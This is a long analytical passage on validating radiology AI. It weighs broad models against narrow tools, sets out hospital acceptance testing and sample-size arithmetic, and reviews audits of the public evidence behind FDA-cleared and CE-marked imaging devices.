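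A model can also be broad within one part of the body. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, which answers open questions about any brain scan but none about the abdomen. Its developers at the University of Michigan trained it on nearly a million brain studies from their own health system. On 31,975 questions about scans from Michigan and 24 public datasets, it beat GPT-5.4, an earlier general-purpose model from OpenAI, by an average of 15.9 percentage points, Google's Gemma 4 by 16.9, and NeuroVFM, a specialised model for brain scans, by 23.0. Neuro-VL is narrower than GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 but can do more than NeuroVFM. A hospital might reasonably choose a broad model for each part of the body, which would still leave it with several models, though far fewer than if it used a separate tool for each narrow task.

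In each of these contests, the team that ran the test had built the winning model, and none of the models tested was on sale to hospitals. *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies from the wider field published up to March 2026. It found that radiology's foundation models transfer promisingly to new tasks, but that researchers have done too little of the testing that would support using them in hospitals. Vergara-Richart and colleagues work at Quibim, one of the makers that supported Harrison.ai's petition.

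Aidoc says its model raises roughly a tenth as many false alerts as the best single-condition products on sale, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* (2026). The model's mean specificity is 98%, so if the comparison counted false alarms per scan without the finding, the rival products' specificity would be only about 80%. The announcement doesn't include those products' names or indicate whether they read the same scans, so the claim is of little use to a hospital.

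### One reading of the whole scan

A bundle gives the radiologist a list of separate answers that may not fit together. Works in Progress points out that even on platforms that run dozens or hundreds of models from different makers, each model looks for its own finding independently. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) explains how a doctor who acts on one output after another can end up with an unsafe plan even when every model is accurate. Two models may assume different patient populations, draw organ boundaries differently or use different thresholds.

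A system that takes in everything about the patient could avoid some of these errors. One radiologist told Works in Progress about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they make on the image. Software with access to the notes from the operation could use them to discount the streaks. Dogra and colleagues want generalist systems to use age, medical history and operation notes for this purpose, according to HealthManagement's summary of their commentary, *Generalist Radiology AI Advancing Finance Operations and Care*. They also want the systems to compare each scan with earlier ones, so that a lesion that hasn't changed in years doesn't trigger a new alert every time. Harrison.ai says its latest model already uses the patient's history and earlier scans, but the model is available only for research, according to AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai updates radiology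 foundation model*.

A broad model can still contradict itself. A multi-finding model, for example, may produce eleven yes-or-no answers from shared internal components with nothing forcing them to agree. An open-ended system that writes a report is more likely to give a consistent account, but that account can be consistent and still wrong. When two separate tools disagree, the radiologist at least knows to look again.

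Context can also mislead a model. Zhao and colleagues gave models 320 brain scans that radiologists had reported as normal. With a neutral question, GPT-5.4 avoided inventing a serious abnormality 87.7% of the time. This fell to 64.1% when the question was worded as if an abnormality were present, and to 51.4% when it also named a location. On 246 scans that did show a brain tumour or a stroke, GPT-5.4 gave a compatible diagnosis 99.6% of the time when the prompt contained the right answer and 44.5% of the time when it contained a wrong one. The rate for Neuro-VL, whose training had included examples of false assumptions, fell only from 95.1% to 90.2%. Developers can therefore reduce the problem, but testers have to check for it. A narrow tool that takes only the image as input does not need to be tested with a misleading medical history.

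A broad system is attractive for validation because one test might replace many. Testers would compare the system's complete reading of each scan with an expert's, instead of testing eleven tools and then their combination. That works if they can agree on how to score a complete reading, and if the test cases include the incomplete and mistaken notes that real patients arrive with. Xu and colleagues would rather keep the components separate, have software check that they are compatible, and send conflicts to a doctor. They accept that the combined pathway then needs its own validation evidence, which is work a broad system is supposed to avoid.

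### One contract and one version

The simplest argument for a generalist system is administrative, and hospital managers may well find it the most persuasive. Each narrow tool has its own price, security review and connection to the hospital's image archive. Staff have to agree what the tool is for, check that it works on local scanners and monitor it afterwards. Dogra and colleagues argue that with a generalist system, a hospital would go through procurement, planning and integration once. They don't think platforms that bundle tools from many makers fully solve the problem, because prices and clinical scope still vary from tool to tool. According to Radiology Business' *Experts push for new generalist radiology AI models*, they consider the growth in costs with each added tool unsustainable.

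How much of this counts as a saving in validation depends on how the work divides:

```
total work = (products × work per product) + (findings × work per finding)
```

A hospital connects the software and arranges access to test scans mostly once per product, but it must establish whether patients really had a condition, such as appendicitis, separately for each finding. Suppose, for illustration, that it spends ten days on each product and two on each finding. Eleven narrow tools then take 132 days, and one model with eleven findings takes 32. If the figures are reversed, the narrow tools still take 132 days, but the single model takes 112. A single model therefore saves a large share of the validation work only to the extent that per-product work makes up most of it.

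Having a single version to track also helps less than it seems to, because the hospital has fewer updates to follow but each may affect every finding. Some of the flexibility that supporters promote would undo the advantage. Moor and colleagues suggest that a hospital could teach a generalist model to read X-rays from a new scanner by including a few examples in a prompt. Carey reports that Dogra and colleagues likewise expect generalist models to cope better with drift because they can adapt from a handful of cases, although hospitals would still have to monitor them. If a hundred hospitals each supplied their own examples, they would be running a hundred slightly different systems under one version number, and the results of testing the original would not fully apply to any of them.

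### Breadth and the number of claims

A maker whose system detects 54 diseases is making 54 claims about accuracy, even if it sells the system as one product. This objection applies to all four arguments for a broad system. Wider coverage adds claims, while shared learning, consistent readings and simpler contracts don't remove the need to prove the existing ones. Moor and colleagues largely conceded the point in 2023, writing that generalist models would be "uniquely difficult to validate" because users could set tasks that nobody had tried before. They also warned that a flaw in the shared model would spread to everything built on it.

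Dogra and colleagues reply that regulators could clear each function of a generalist system individually. A maker might get its system cleared for appendicitis and kidney stones this year and add pancreatitis when it has the evidence. One maker can prove the same number of claims more cheaply by testing them together.

Validating one system for eleven findings takes about a fifth as many scans as validating eleven separate tools. For each finding, the sensitivity test again takes about 114 scans that show it, and measuring a specificity of 98% to within one percentage point takes about 750 that don't. Eleven makers working separately would therefore need about 9,500 scans in total. A single maker could collect 114 scans for each finding and add 750 that show none of the eleven, for a total of about 2,000, because a scan that shows appendicitis also serves as a negative case for kidney stones.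 Experts would have to give about 22,000 answers instead of 9,500, since each of the 2,000 scans needs an answer for all eleven findings. But a radiologist who has already opened a scan can work through a checklist faster than someone opening a new scan for every answer.

The same saving would be possible with narrow tools if an independent body assembled the 2,000 scans and ran all eleven products on them. A single maker has the advantage of not having to persuade ten competitors to take part.

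The reply works for any system whose functions somebody can list. It doesn't cover questions that a doctor makes up at the workstation. The ability to answer those questions distinguishes an open-ended system from one with a long list of fixed functions, and some researchers would test it more the way examiners test a trainee. Moor and colleagues propose that the software should warn users when they go beyond its approved uses. For the software to do that, its maker would still need a list of approved uses, with evidence for each.

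## The case for testing each use at each hospital

A maker's evidence comes from other hospitals' patients, however thorough it is. Some researchers therefore care less about whether a hospital buys one model or eleven than about whether anyone has tested each use on that hospital's patients and scanners. They consider clearance a good reason to try a product, but think a hospital should rely on the product only after testing it on its own scans.

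### Why no model stays validated

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, a letter to Nature Medicine, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that each hospital should test a model before deploying it and repeat the test at intervals, as engineers who run machine-learning systems in other industries already do. They say researchers should follow external validation with studies of whether a model helps in practice, but rarely do, so external validation has become the final test. They also object that researchers often pick external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places where hospitals will use the model. Companies sell one model across many countries, and good results on a few datasets are weak evidence of how it will perform for the next customer.

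Their clearest example is a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. It uses information about how care is organised as well as about the patient's body. They write that if it worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how. A model that reads CT scans seems different, because an inflamed appendix looks much the same in all three cities.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives an example suggesting that imaging has the same problem. Researchers trained a model to detect fractures on hip X-rays, and it reached an AUC of 78%. When they compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, build, pain and recent falls, the AUC dropped to 67%. When they also matched patients on details such as the scanner model and the urgency of the request, it dropped to 52%,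 barely better than guessing. The model had apparently learned much more about which patients went to which machine than about fractures, so a hospital that organises its X-ray rooms differently could not rely on it to reach 78%.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that validation is never finished because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of the tumours at specialist cancer centres were malignant, compared with 10% at the other centres. Experts also disagree about the right answers. When seven radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they all agreed on only 52.

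Changes in a model's accuracy over time can be hard to see in the usual figures. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, ranked patients about equally well throughout a decade of British and Irish data, but by the end it predicted an average risk of 7.6% when only 2.8% of patients died. Similarly, if a new scanner slightly lowers every score from an imaging tool with a fixed threshold, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but sensitivity falls because some real cases now score below the threshold.

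Youssef and colleagues would replace external validation, whereas Van Calster and colleagues want much more of it, at many sites, with a local test before each hospital starts using a model. The second position is easier to defend because a hospital choosing between two products needs evidence before it installs either, and only tests at other hospitals can supply it.

Youssef and colleagues also expect hospitals to retrain models on the data they collect. They cite Epic, an electronic records supplier, which announced after criticism that it would tune its sepsis-warning model to each hospital's patients. Hospitals have less freedom with a locked imaging product, because the maker is responsible for changes and may need the FDA's agreement to make them. In radiology, then, a local test mostly helps a hospital decide whether to accept a product, restrict its use or send it back.

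### Regulating uses instead of models

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion from law and computer science in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They recommend that regulators generally target how people use AI and the effects of that use, not the model's technical design. The same general-purpose model might screen job applicants and write children's stories. Those uses carry different risks, so a rule that covers all of them can refer only to what they share, such as the model's size or the computing power behind it, which are poor guides to harm.

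General-purpose models are also harder to test than systems built for one task. With a single-task system, evaluators know what to measure, can define the inputs it will receive, and can repeat one another's results. With a general-purpose model, they tend to measure broad abilities such as reasoning, and Wang and colleagues consider the link between those abilities and performance on a real task "often quite tenuous". Fine-tuning and prompting can also change the model's behaviour after the test.

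American rules for imaging AI already follow much of this advice, since each clearance covers a stated indication rather than the model in general. The argument matters more for broad systems, because a high score on a general radiology exam would not show how often a system misses appendicitis. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* makes the same objection within health care, rejecting the idea that a general-purpose model merits a general-purpose evaluation. A multi-finding model avoids most of this problem because its list of outputs is fixed.

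This argument supports testing each use, but not necessarily at each hospital, since one national trial could test a use thoroughly. The case for repeating the test locally depends on whether hospitals differ enough, in the ways Van Calster and colleagues describe, for the national result to mislead some of them.

### An acceptance test in order

The American College of Radiology (2026) approved its first practice parameter, or formal guideline, for imaging AI, which it wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The guideline recommends that practices run a local acceptance test, but it is not a legal standard of care. Suppose the hospital with the eleven urgent abdominal conditions follows that advice, starting with appendicitis.

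A hospital first chooses which of the AI's findings it will rely on, and for which patients and scans. A group that includes a radiologist then sets the limits for acceptance, for example a sensitivity of at least 90% and no more than three false alarms per 100 scans. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends that practices agree on these limits before the evaluation. If they wait until afterward, people who have spent six months negotiating a contract may find reasons to accept a sensitivity of 84%.

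Next, the hospital collects recent scans from its own archive. The guideline recommends a mix of scanner makers, models, settings and image quality, including low-dose scans where the hospital uses them. Scans from a machine the hospital replaced last year are of little use. The hospital should also leave out any scans it gave the AI's maker for training.

The hospital then needs a reference standard. The easiest to obtain is the original radiology report, but any case the radiologist missed will count as normal. Other experts can catch some of these misses by rereading the scans without seeing the software's output. For appendicitis, the hospital can also check who had surgery and what the pathologist found. The hospital has an advantage over many makers here because it holds the patients' later records.

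The hospital then runs the software silently, recording the output without showing it to the radiologists treating patients. It can start with archived scans and continue with new ones as they arrive. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends a similar sequence for models that predict complications around surgery, with a silent run after the test on past data and before clinical use. Running the software on new scans can expose faults that an archive test would miss, such as scans that never reach the software or results that arrive after the radiologist has finished.

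A short silent run measures false alarms much better than missed cases. A hospital that performs 40 abdominal CT scans a day would collect 1,120 in four weeks. If 1% showed appendicitis, it would have about 11 cases, far too few to measure sensitivity. But the other 1,109 scans would be enough to measure a specificity of 98% to within about 0.8 percentage points. The hospital therefore needs archived scans to measure sensitivity, but it can use the silent run to measure specificity and find technical faults.

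A silent run also cannot show how radiologists respond to the alerts. Youssef and colleagues count differences in that response among the main reasons for testing locally, so by their reasoning a hospital needs a further test in which some doctors see the output. The college's guideline lets a practice do this by trying the software with a small number of users first.

Finally, the group compares the results with its limits and decides whether to accept the tool, reject it, or accept it only on scanners where it performed well. Under the guideline, practices should also decide who has the authority to take a tool offline.

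### How many scans the test needs

Rearranging the formula for a confidence interval gives the number of scans with the finding, n, that the hospital needs to measure a sensitivity of p to within a margin of d:

```
n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²
```

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% with a margin of five percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or about 139 scans that show the finding. Van Calster and colleagues cite a similar rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller of the two outcome groups. If the hospital takes consecutive scans and 1% show the finding, it needs about 13,900 scans to get 139 cases.

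| Margin around 90% sensitivity | Scans with the finding | Consecutive scans if 5% have it | Consecutive scans if 1% have it | Consecutive scans if 0.1% have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 700 | 3,500 | 35,000 |
| 5 points | 139 | 2,780 | 13,900 | 139,000 |
| 3 points | 385 | 7,700 | 38,500 | 385,000 |

At 40 scans a day, the CT department would take almost a year to do 13,900 scans. The hospital can use scans from its archive instead of waiting, but somebody has to establish the right answer for each one. At five minutes a scan, that would take one expert about 1,160 hours.

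Even 139 cases may not settle the decision. If the hospital will accept the tool only when the whole 95% interval lies above 85%, the tool must find at least 126 of the 139 cases. A tool with a true sensitivity of 90% will fail about half the time by chance, whereas one with a true sensitivity of 95% will nearly always pass. Results for separate scanners are even less precise. If the 139 cases are divided equally among three makes, each has about 46, and the margin of error for each is almost nine points.

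Here too, the hospital needs 139 cases of each finding, whether it is testing one model or eleven tools. If it uses consecutive scans, the same 13,900 scans will supply enough cases of every finding that appears in at least 1% of them. The rarest finding determines how many scans the hospital needs.

The maker of a single system needs fewer scans because it can use each one for all eleven findings. A hospital already has the scans and can reuse them in the same way with any combination of products. In a local test, a single system therefore saves only the work of connecting ten more products and watching their silent runs.

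### Choosing known cases

A hospital can avoid reading 13,900 scans by searching its records for 139 known cases of appendicitis and adding about 750 scans without appendicitis, which are enough to measure a specificity of 98% to within one percentage point. Reading these 889 scans takes about 74 hours instead of 1,160.

The hospital chose how many appendicitis cases to include, so it can't read the positive predictive value directly from the results. It can correct for this if it knows how common appendicitis is among its own scans.

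Cases that nobody found are harder to correct for. Suppose 150 archived scans really show appendicitis, but radiologists reported only 139 of them. The software flags 129 of those 139 and four of the 11 that the radiologists missed. A test on the known cases gives a sensitivity of 92.8%, above the limit of 90%. The true figure is 133 out of 150, or 88.7%, which is below the limit. The missed cases are likely to be the subtle ones, and they are also the ones the hospital most wants help with.

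If the hospital picks only normal scans as its 750 without the finding, the test may understate false alarms because it leaves out the inflamed bowels and old surgical scars that might cause them. Drawing those 750 at random from recent scans without the finding avoids this. A reasonable compromise is to measure sensitivity on known cases, treat the result as somewhat too high, and have experts read a random sample of the scans reported as negative to estimate how many cases the radiologists missed.

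### Who has the capacity

For eleven findings, the shorter test needs about 1,530 scans with a finding and 750 without. An expert who spent ten minutes checking each scan for all eleven findings would need about 380 hours. If a thousand hospitals each ran this test, they would use about 380,000 hours of expert time to test one set of products.

Many hospitals appear to do some local testing, though surveys don't show whether it is nearly this thorough. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in Health Affairs in 2025 that about 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of those, 61% had tested accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. Healthcare Dive reported that hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, developed their own models or belonged to larger health systems.

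Newer figures are higher. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated the accuracy of at least some of it in 2024, up from 80% in 2023, and 71% had evaluated all or most of it, up from 63%. The 61% in the Health Affairs study is close to that 63%, so it probably counts only hospitals that tested all or most of their models.

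These numbers deserve some caution because only 51% of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and 15% of those using predictive AI said they did not know whether anyone had evaluated its accuracy. A hospital could also answer yes whether it had checked 20 patients or 20,000.

The survey also covered models that work through the electronic health record, such as those that predict which inpatients will get worse. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025. Of those hospitals, 73% got all of these tools from sources other than their record supplier, so the testing figures may miss much of imaging AI. *Validation and Trust* (UPMC Enterprises, 2026), a much smaller survey of health system leaders, reports significant gaps in validation and in the environments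 hospitals have for testing.

Even with more money, a small hospital would have too few cases to test a tool quickly. If it performs ten abdominal CT scans a day and 1% show appendicitis, it sees about 37 cases a year. After a year, it could measure a sensitivity of 90% only to within about ten percentage points. Reaching 139 cases would take almost four years, and by then the hospital might have a new scanner or software version.

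### Shared services and accreditation

Hospitals could share much of the work. The college's guideline lets practices rely on their parent organisation, the vendor or a regional group for some of the staff they need. The college also runs Assess-AI, a registry that checks the output of AI tools in use against radiologists' reports and lets a hospital compare its results with those of others using AI for the same purpose. Its listed uses include bleeding in the brain and collapsed lungs, but not appendicitis, bowel obstruction or kidney stones. Agreement with reports is a weaker standard than a fresh expert reading, because a case that both the radiologist and the software missed counts as agreement.

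Pooling cases across hospitals helps when each has only a few, but it makes the test less local. Ten small hospitals with 14 cases each could together measure a tool's average sensitivity reasonably well. If the true sensitivity was 92% at nine of them and 70% at the tenth because of an unusual scanner, the average would be 89.8%, which would not reveal the problem at the tenth. The tool would find about ten of the 14 cases there, compared with about 13 at each of the other hospitals. But even if the true sensitivity was 92% at all ten, there would be about a one-in-five chance that the tool would find ten or fewer cases at one or more of them.

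Van Calster and colleagues recommend measuring how much a tool's performance varies across many sites. If it performs almost identically at 50 varied hospitals, a small hospital can reasonably check only for technical faults and obvious failures. If results vary widely, the hospital should run a proper local test or wait. External validation at enough sites would show where local validation matters most, which is another reason not to replace one with the other.

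Accreditation is meant to make sure that hospitals meet their responsibilities when they use AI. Under the American College of Radiology's ARCH-AI programme, a site attests that it follows certain practices. The college's *Site Attestation Information* lists among them a documented process for local experts to assess models on local data. In 2026 the Joint Commission, a major accreditor of American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI, supported by guidance from the Coalition for Health AI. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification.

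Both programmes recognise a hospital's procedures without showing that a particular tool works there. The lawyer Tonoc Bonilla (2026) notes that the Joint Commission's certification does not validate any specific AI product. The college's guideline lets each practice choose the number of scans and the acceptance limits, so a hospital could follow it with a test too small to detect a serious problem. Accreditors could ask hospitals to submit the size and results of their acceptance tests, as well as proof that they have a process. This would give small hospitals evidence on variation between sites that they cannot produce themselves.

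## What evidence stands behind cleared devices

A hospital that can't thoroughly test a product itself depends on the evidence the maker gave the FDA, only part of which is public. Several research teams have reviewed the public documents, and Lunde and five colleagues published the largest of these reviews in PLOS Digital Health in August 2026. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices they examined (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time instead of using old records. Only three devices had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or a return to hospital.

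### Registered trials

The team collected trial registration numbers from the pages where the FDA posts its 510(k) summaries and checked them by hand. It then searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for publications that cited those numbers. In a separate search, it paired the names of devices and makers with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission".

Only 12 of the 34 trials had posted results, and 12 had led to a peer-reviewed paper. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials. In 28, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure, and only nine enrolled more than 500 people. Among the larger specialties, radiology had the fewest trials relative to its number of devices, with three trials for 1,059 devices (0.3%), compared with 9.5% for cardiovascular devices.

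The 2.5% figure probably underestimates the share of devices that have had a prospective trial. Lunde and colleagues could find a trial only if the FDA's page linked to it, so they would have missed any that a maker began after clearance. They also did not search systematically for unregistered studies and could not open every summary. However, they classified four of the 34 trials as retrospective, so the total slightly overstates the number of prospective trials they found.

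The lack of a trial matters less for judging a device's accuracy than for judging whether it benefits patients. Locked software that reads only the image should give the same output whether the scan is an hour or a year old. Researchers can therefore use archived scans to measure its sensitivity and specificity, provided they resemble the scans it will read in use, but archived scans cannot show whether patients benefit.

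### Five counts of prospective studies

Earlier teams also counted prospective studies, and their results differ widely. Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford examined 130 devices the FDA authorised from 2015 to 2020 and, according to Stanford HAI's *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately?* (2021), found that makers had tested most of them only on historical data. Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues covered 521 devices in 2024, according to AuntMinnie's *Commercial AI devices lack clinical validation, study finds*. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* drew on the FDA's decision summaries for 691 devices. Windecker, Baj and colleagues extracted details of 903 devices from the FDA's website for *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025).

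| Study | Devices | Authorised | With a prospective study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 130 | 2015 to 2020 | 4 (3%) |
| Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues | 521 | 1995 to 2022 | 148 (28%) |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | 1995 to July 2023 | 53 (8%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 1995 to August 2024 | 53 (6%) |
| Lunde and colleagues | 1,357 | to December 2025 | 34 (2.5%), registered trials only |

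Nearly all of the 521 devices should also be among the 903, so the number with a prospective study should not have fallen from 148 to 53. The teams must have used different sources or definitions. Missing information may explain much of the difference. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical study for 505 devices, but the documents did not give the study's design for 259 of them. The number with a prospective study could therefore be anywhere from 53 to 312, depending on how many of those 259 studies were prospective.

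### No study, no publication, or too limited a study

A device may lack good public evidence because nobody studied it, because its maker kept a study's results private, or because the published study covered too few hospitals or patient groups to be much use elsewhere. These gaps need different remedies, but articles about the audits often treat them as one.

Windecker and colleagues sorted 903 devices by what their documents reported about clinical studies. They found a reported study for 505 devices (55.9%) and a statement that the maker had not done one for 218 (24.1%). For the other 180 (19.9%), the documents included neither. Only the 218 clearly had no study, and some of those may not be diagnostic tools. About a quarter of the 903 devices combine software with hardware, and AI radiology products include software that removes noise from images. The maker of such software might test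 image quality without measuring how often anyone finds a disease.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a review of the language people use about AI, reports that 24% of the same 903 devices had no clinical study and that 44% had studies "not reported publicly". The 44% appears to be the 24.1% without a study plus the 19.9% with no information. If so, the review counts the devices without a study twice and assumes that those with no information had one.

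News reports on the 521 devices made a similar mistake. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them, or 43%. MedTech Dive wrote that these tools "lack clinical evidence", and Health Imaging's headline went further, saying that nearly half of FDA-cleared AI medical devices had not been validated on patient data. Some of the devices had never been validated on human data, but the 43% figure is the share without published clinical validation data.

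Wu and colleagues at Stanford found no publicly reported test at more than one site for 93 of the 130 devices, but only four of those 93 are known to have used a single site. HealthITAnalytics' *FDA Evaluations of Medical AI Devices Show Limitations* adds that the number of sites was public for only 41 devices, of which four used one site and eight used two. The number for the other 89 was not public.

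The reported tests are often small. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, the median number of sites was four and the median sample was 300, among devices whose summaries gave these figures. Aidoc's appendicitis test, with 280 scans, was about typical. If half of 300 scans show the finding, a measured sensitivity of 95% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. If a quarter of the patients with the finding are over 75, the margin for that age group is about seven points. Testing at few sites is also risky because a model's accuracy often drops at a new hospital.

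Most makers do not publish subgroup results. Windecker and colleagues found information on sex subgroups for 28.7% of the 505 devices with a clinical study and on age subgroups for 23.2%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, which covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024, found race or ethnicity in only 15.5% of summaries. *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* found an explicit description of testing on children for only 18.7% of devices labelled for them. Doctors who treat children have reason to be cautious about the rest, although some makers may have done the tests and left them out of the summary.

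### What the public summaries leave out

Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute argue that critics of the FDA often confuse rigour, the quality of a study, with transparency, how much of the study outsiders can see. For example, a manufacturer might run an excellent test at ten hospitals but describe it in only two sentences.

Diab and Lotter have developed FDA-cleared devices. Carey reports in *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* that, in their experience, the FDA expects test data from several hospitals that took no part in training the model, and from patients who resemble the intended population. FDA guidance seems to let makers of some measurement software test it only on artificial data, but Diab and Lotter suspect that nearly all of them have used real clinical data, whether or not the summary mentions it. The preprint *Rigor and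 transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* makes the same argument and refers to "unwritten rules" that its authors learned while developing cleared devices.

The FDA's record of holds gives this reply some support, since it suggests that reviewers examine makers' tests. Still, developers of cleared devices benefit when people trust clearance, and outsiders cannot check a claim about confidential files. The reply is also much more convincing for accuracy than for patient outcomes. A company whose software had been shown to save lives would want its customers to know, so the FDA's files are unlikely to contain many unpublished trials with that result.

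Lunde and colleagues accept that missing public evidence does not prove the FDA's oversight is poor. They object that, without it, hospitals and patients cannot judge whether a device improves care. A summary may not even let them judge the device's accuracy. Among the 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, the summaries gave sensitivity for 24%, sample size for fewer than half and number of sites for 18%. Without the sample size, a reader can't tell whether a sensitivity of 95% comes from 40 cases or 400. Newer devices are not obviously better documented, since fewer than a fifth of those authorised in 2024 had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity.

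The FDA rarely publishes its reasoning. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the same 903 devices and found an official decision summary, which sets out the evidence and the FDA's rationale, for only 46. Lotter says transparency declines as makers modify a device and obtain further 510(k)s, so the summary for the version a hospital is buying may be the least informative.

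American buyers can still see more of the clinical evidence than buyers in most other countries. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 regulators' databases and found that very few agencies, including the FDA and its Japanese counterpart, publish information on the clinical studies that makers submit. Makers have no duty to publish that evidence and may call it commercially sensitive. When Ong and colleagues wrote to makers to fill the gaps, response rates varied widely. They also found that a product's name could change between the published study and its authorisation, which makes it hard to match the two.

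Fuller summaries would take makers fairly little extra effort, because they have already done the work. Diab and Lotter recommend a mandatory checklist for 510(k) summaries and a performance database run by a third party. The FDA's nonbinding draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes a sample summary with a "model card", a short standard description of a model and its performance. A checklist would also help with the other gaps, since makers would have to report details such as the number of sites.

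### The European record

European law requires device makers to have clinical evidence for a CE mark, but most of that evidence stays private. According to *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*, only makers of implants and devices in the highest risk class must provide a public summary of safety and performance. Researchers who want to audit European products therefore count published papers.

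*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) found peer-reviewed evidence for 36 of 100 CE-marked radiology products as of 2020. A follow-up with almost the same title (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) shows considerable progress. The team searched PubMed, makers' websites and a product register for papers on 173 products listed in March 2023, and found at least one for 66% of them.

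Having one paper is an easy standard to meet, so the team also graded what the papers measured. For 31% of products, up from 18%, at least one paper measured the effect on doctors' decisions, patients or costs, rather than only technical performance and standalone accuracy. However, only 45% of the newer papers were independent of the vendor, 16% were prospective and 11% used data from more than one country. All three shares were slightly lower than before, though the declines could be due to chance.

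Much of the improvement came with time on the market. Among the 85 products in both audits, the share with a paper rose from 39% to 81%. If American products follow the same pattern, any audit of the FDA's list will find many devices without papers partly because so many are new. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025 alone, according to Carey, and few of their makers would have had time to publish a trial by that December. The European audit also stops before two large studies of AI in breast screening, MASAI and PRAIM. Antonissen and colleagues describe these as high-level evidence from real use, which is still uncommon outside breast imaging.

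Published papers do not fully replace disclosure. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored medical AI products on how much information about them was public. Products with peer-reviewed papers scored between 22.7% and 60.9%, and those without scored between 6.4% and 11.8%.

### Narrow tools, the 510(k) standard or too many products

Most of the imaging products behind these figures do one narrow job, but the audits can't show whether narrowness explains the thin evidence, because none compared narrow tools with a group of broad systems. Antonissen and colleagues excluded vendors of multi-task suites, which might have supplied such a group, and Lunde and colleagues had no comparison even with devices that don't use AI. A researcher who wanted to sort devices by breadth would probably have to read the summaries one by one. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled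 Medical Devices* could determine even the type of scan for only 629 of 1,094 radiology devices from the fields available to it.

The audits count against a strong version of the case for narrow tools. Years of certifying these tools separately have not produced a public record that hospitals can routinely use to judge them, even though a single well-defined finding should be easy to test and report. Good evidence may be cheaper to collect for a narrow tool, but a narrow scope does not ensure that the evidence is published.

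Kim (2026), in a law review article, blames the 510(k) standard. Regulators designed it for products such as catheters and leg braces, and Kim considers substantial equivalence fundamentally incompatible with AI. As *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes, 510(k) clearance also does not require prospective testing on people, and a company that can sell its product without a trial has little reason to pay for one. The evidence may also differ between routes. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, 11 of 20 De Novo devices (55%) had a reported safety assessment, compared with 27% of 510(k) devices. But 20 devices is a small sample, and the gap may reflect fuller documents rather than better testing.

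The 510(k) standard can't be the whole explanation. Most cardiovascular AI devices use the same route as radiology devices, yet they have registered trials about 30 times as often. One likely reason is that radiology companies can test their software on hospital archives of millions of scans without recruiting anyone. Europe does not require a predicate for a CE mark, yet a third of its radiology products had no published paper in 2023. Broad products are also subject to the American standard, as Aidoc's eleven-finding model shows.

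The number of products makes the problem harder to fix. Lunde and colleagues propose testing each device after it is cleared, in a trial with at least 2,000 participants that measures outcomes important to patients. Trials of the 255 radiology devices cleared in 2025 would require at least 510,000 participants. Software also changes quickly, and the team concedes that the version in a trial may be obsolete by the time the trial ends.

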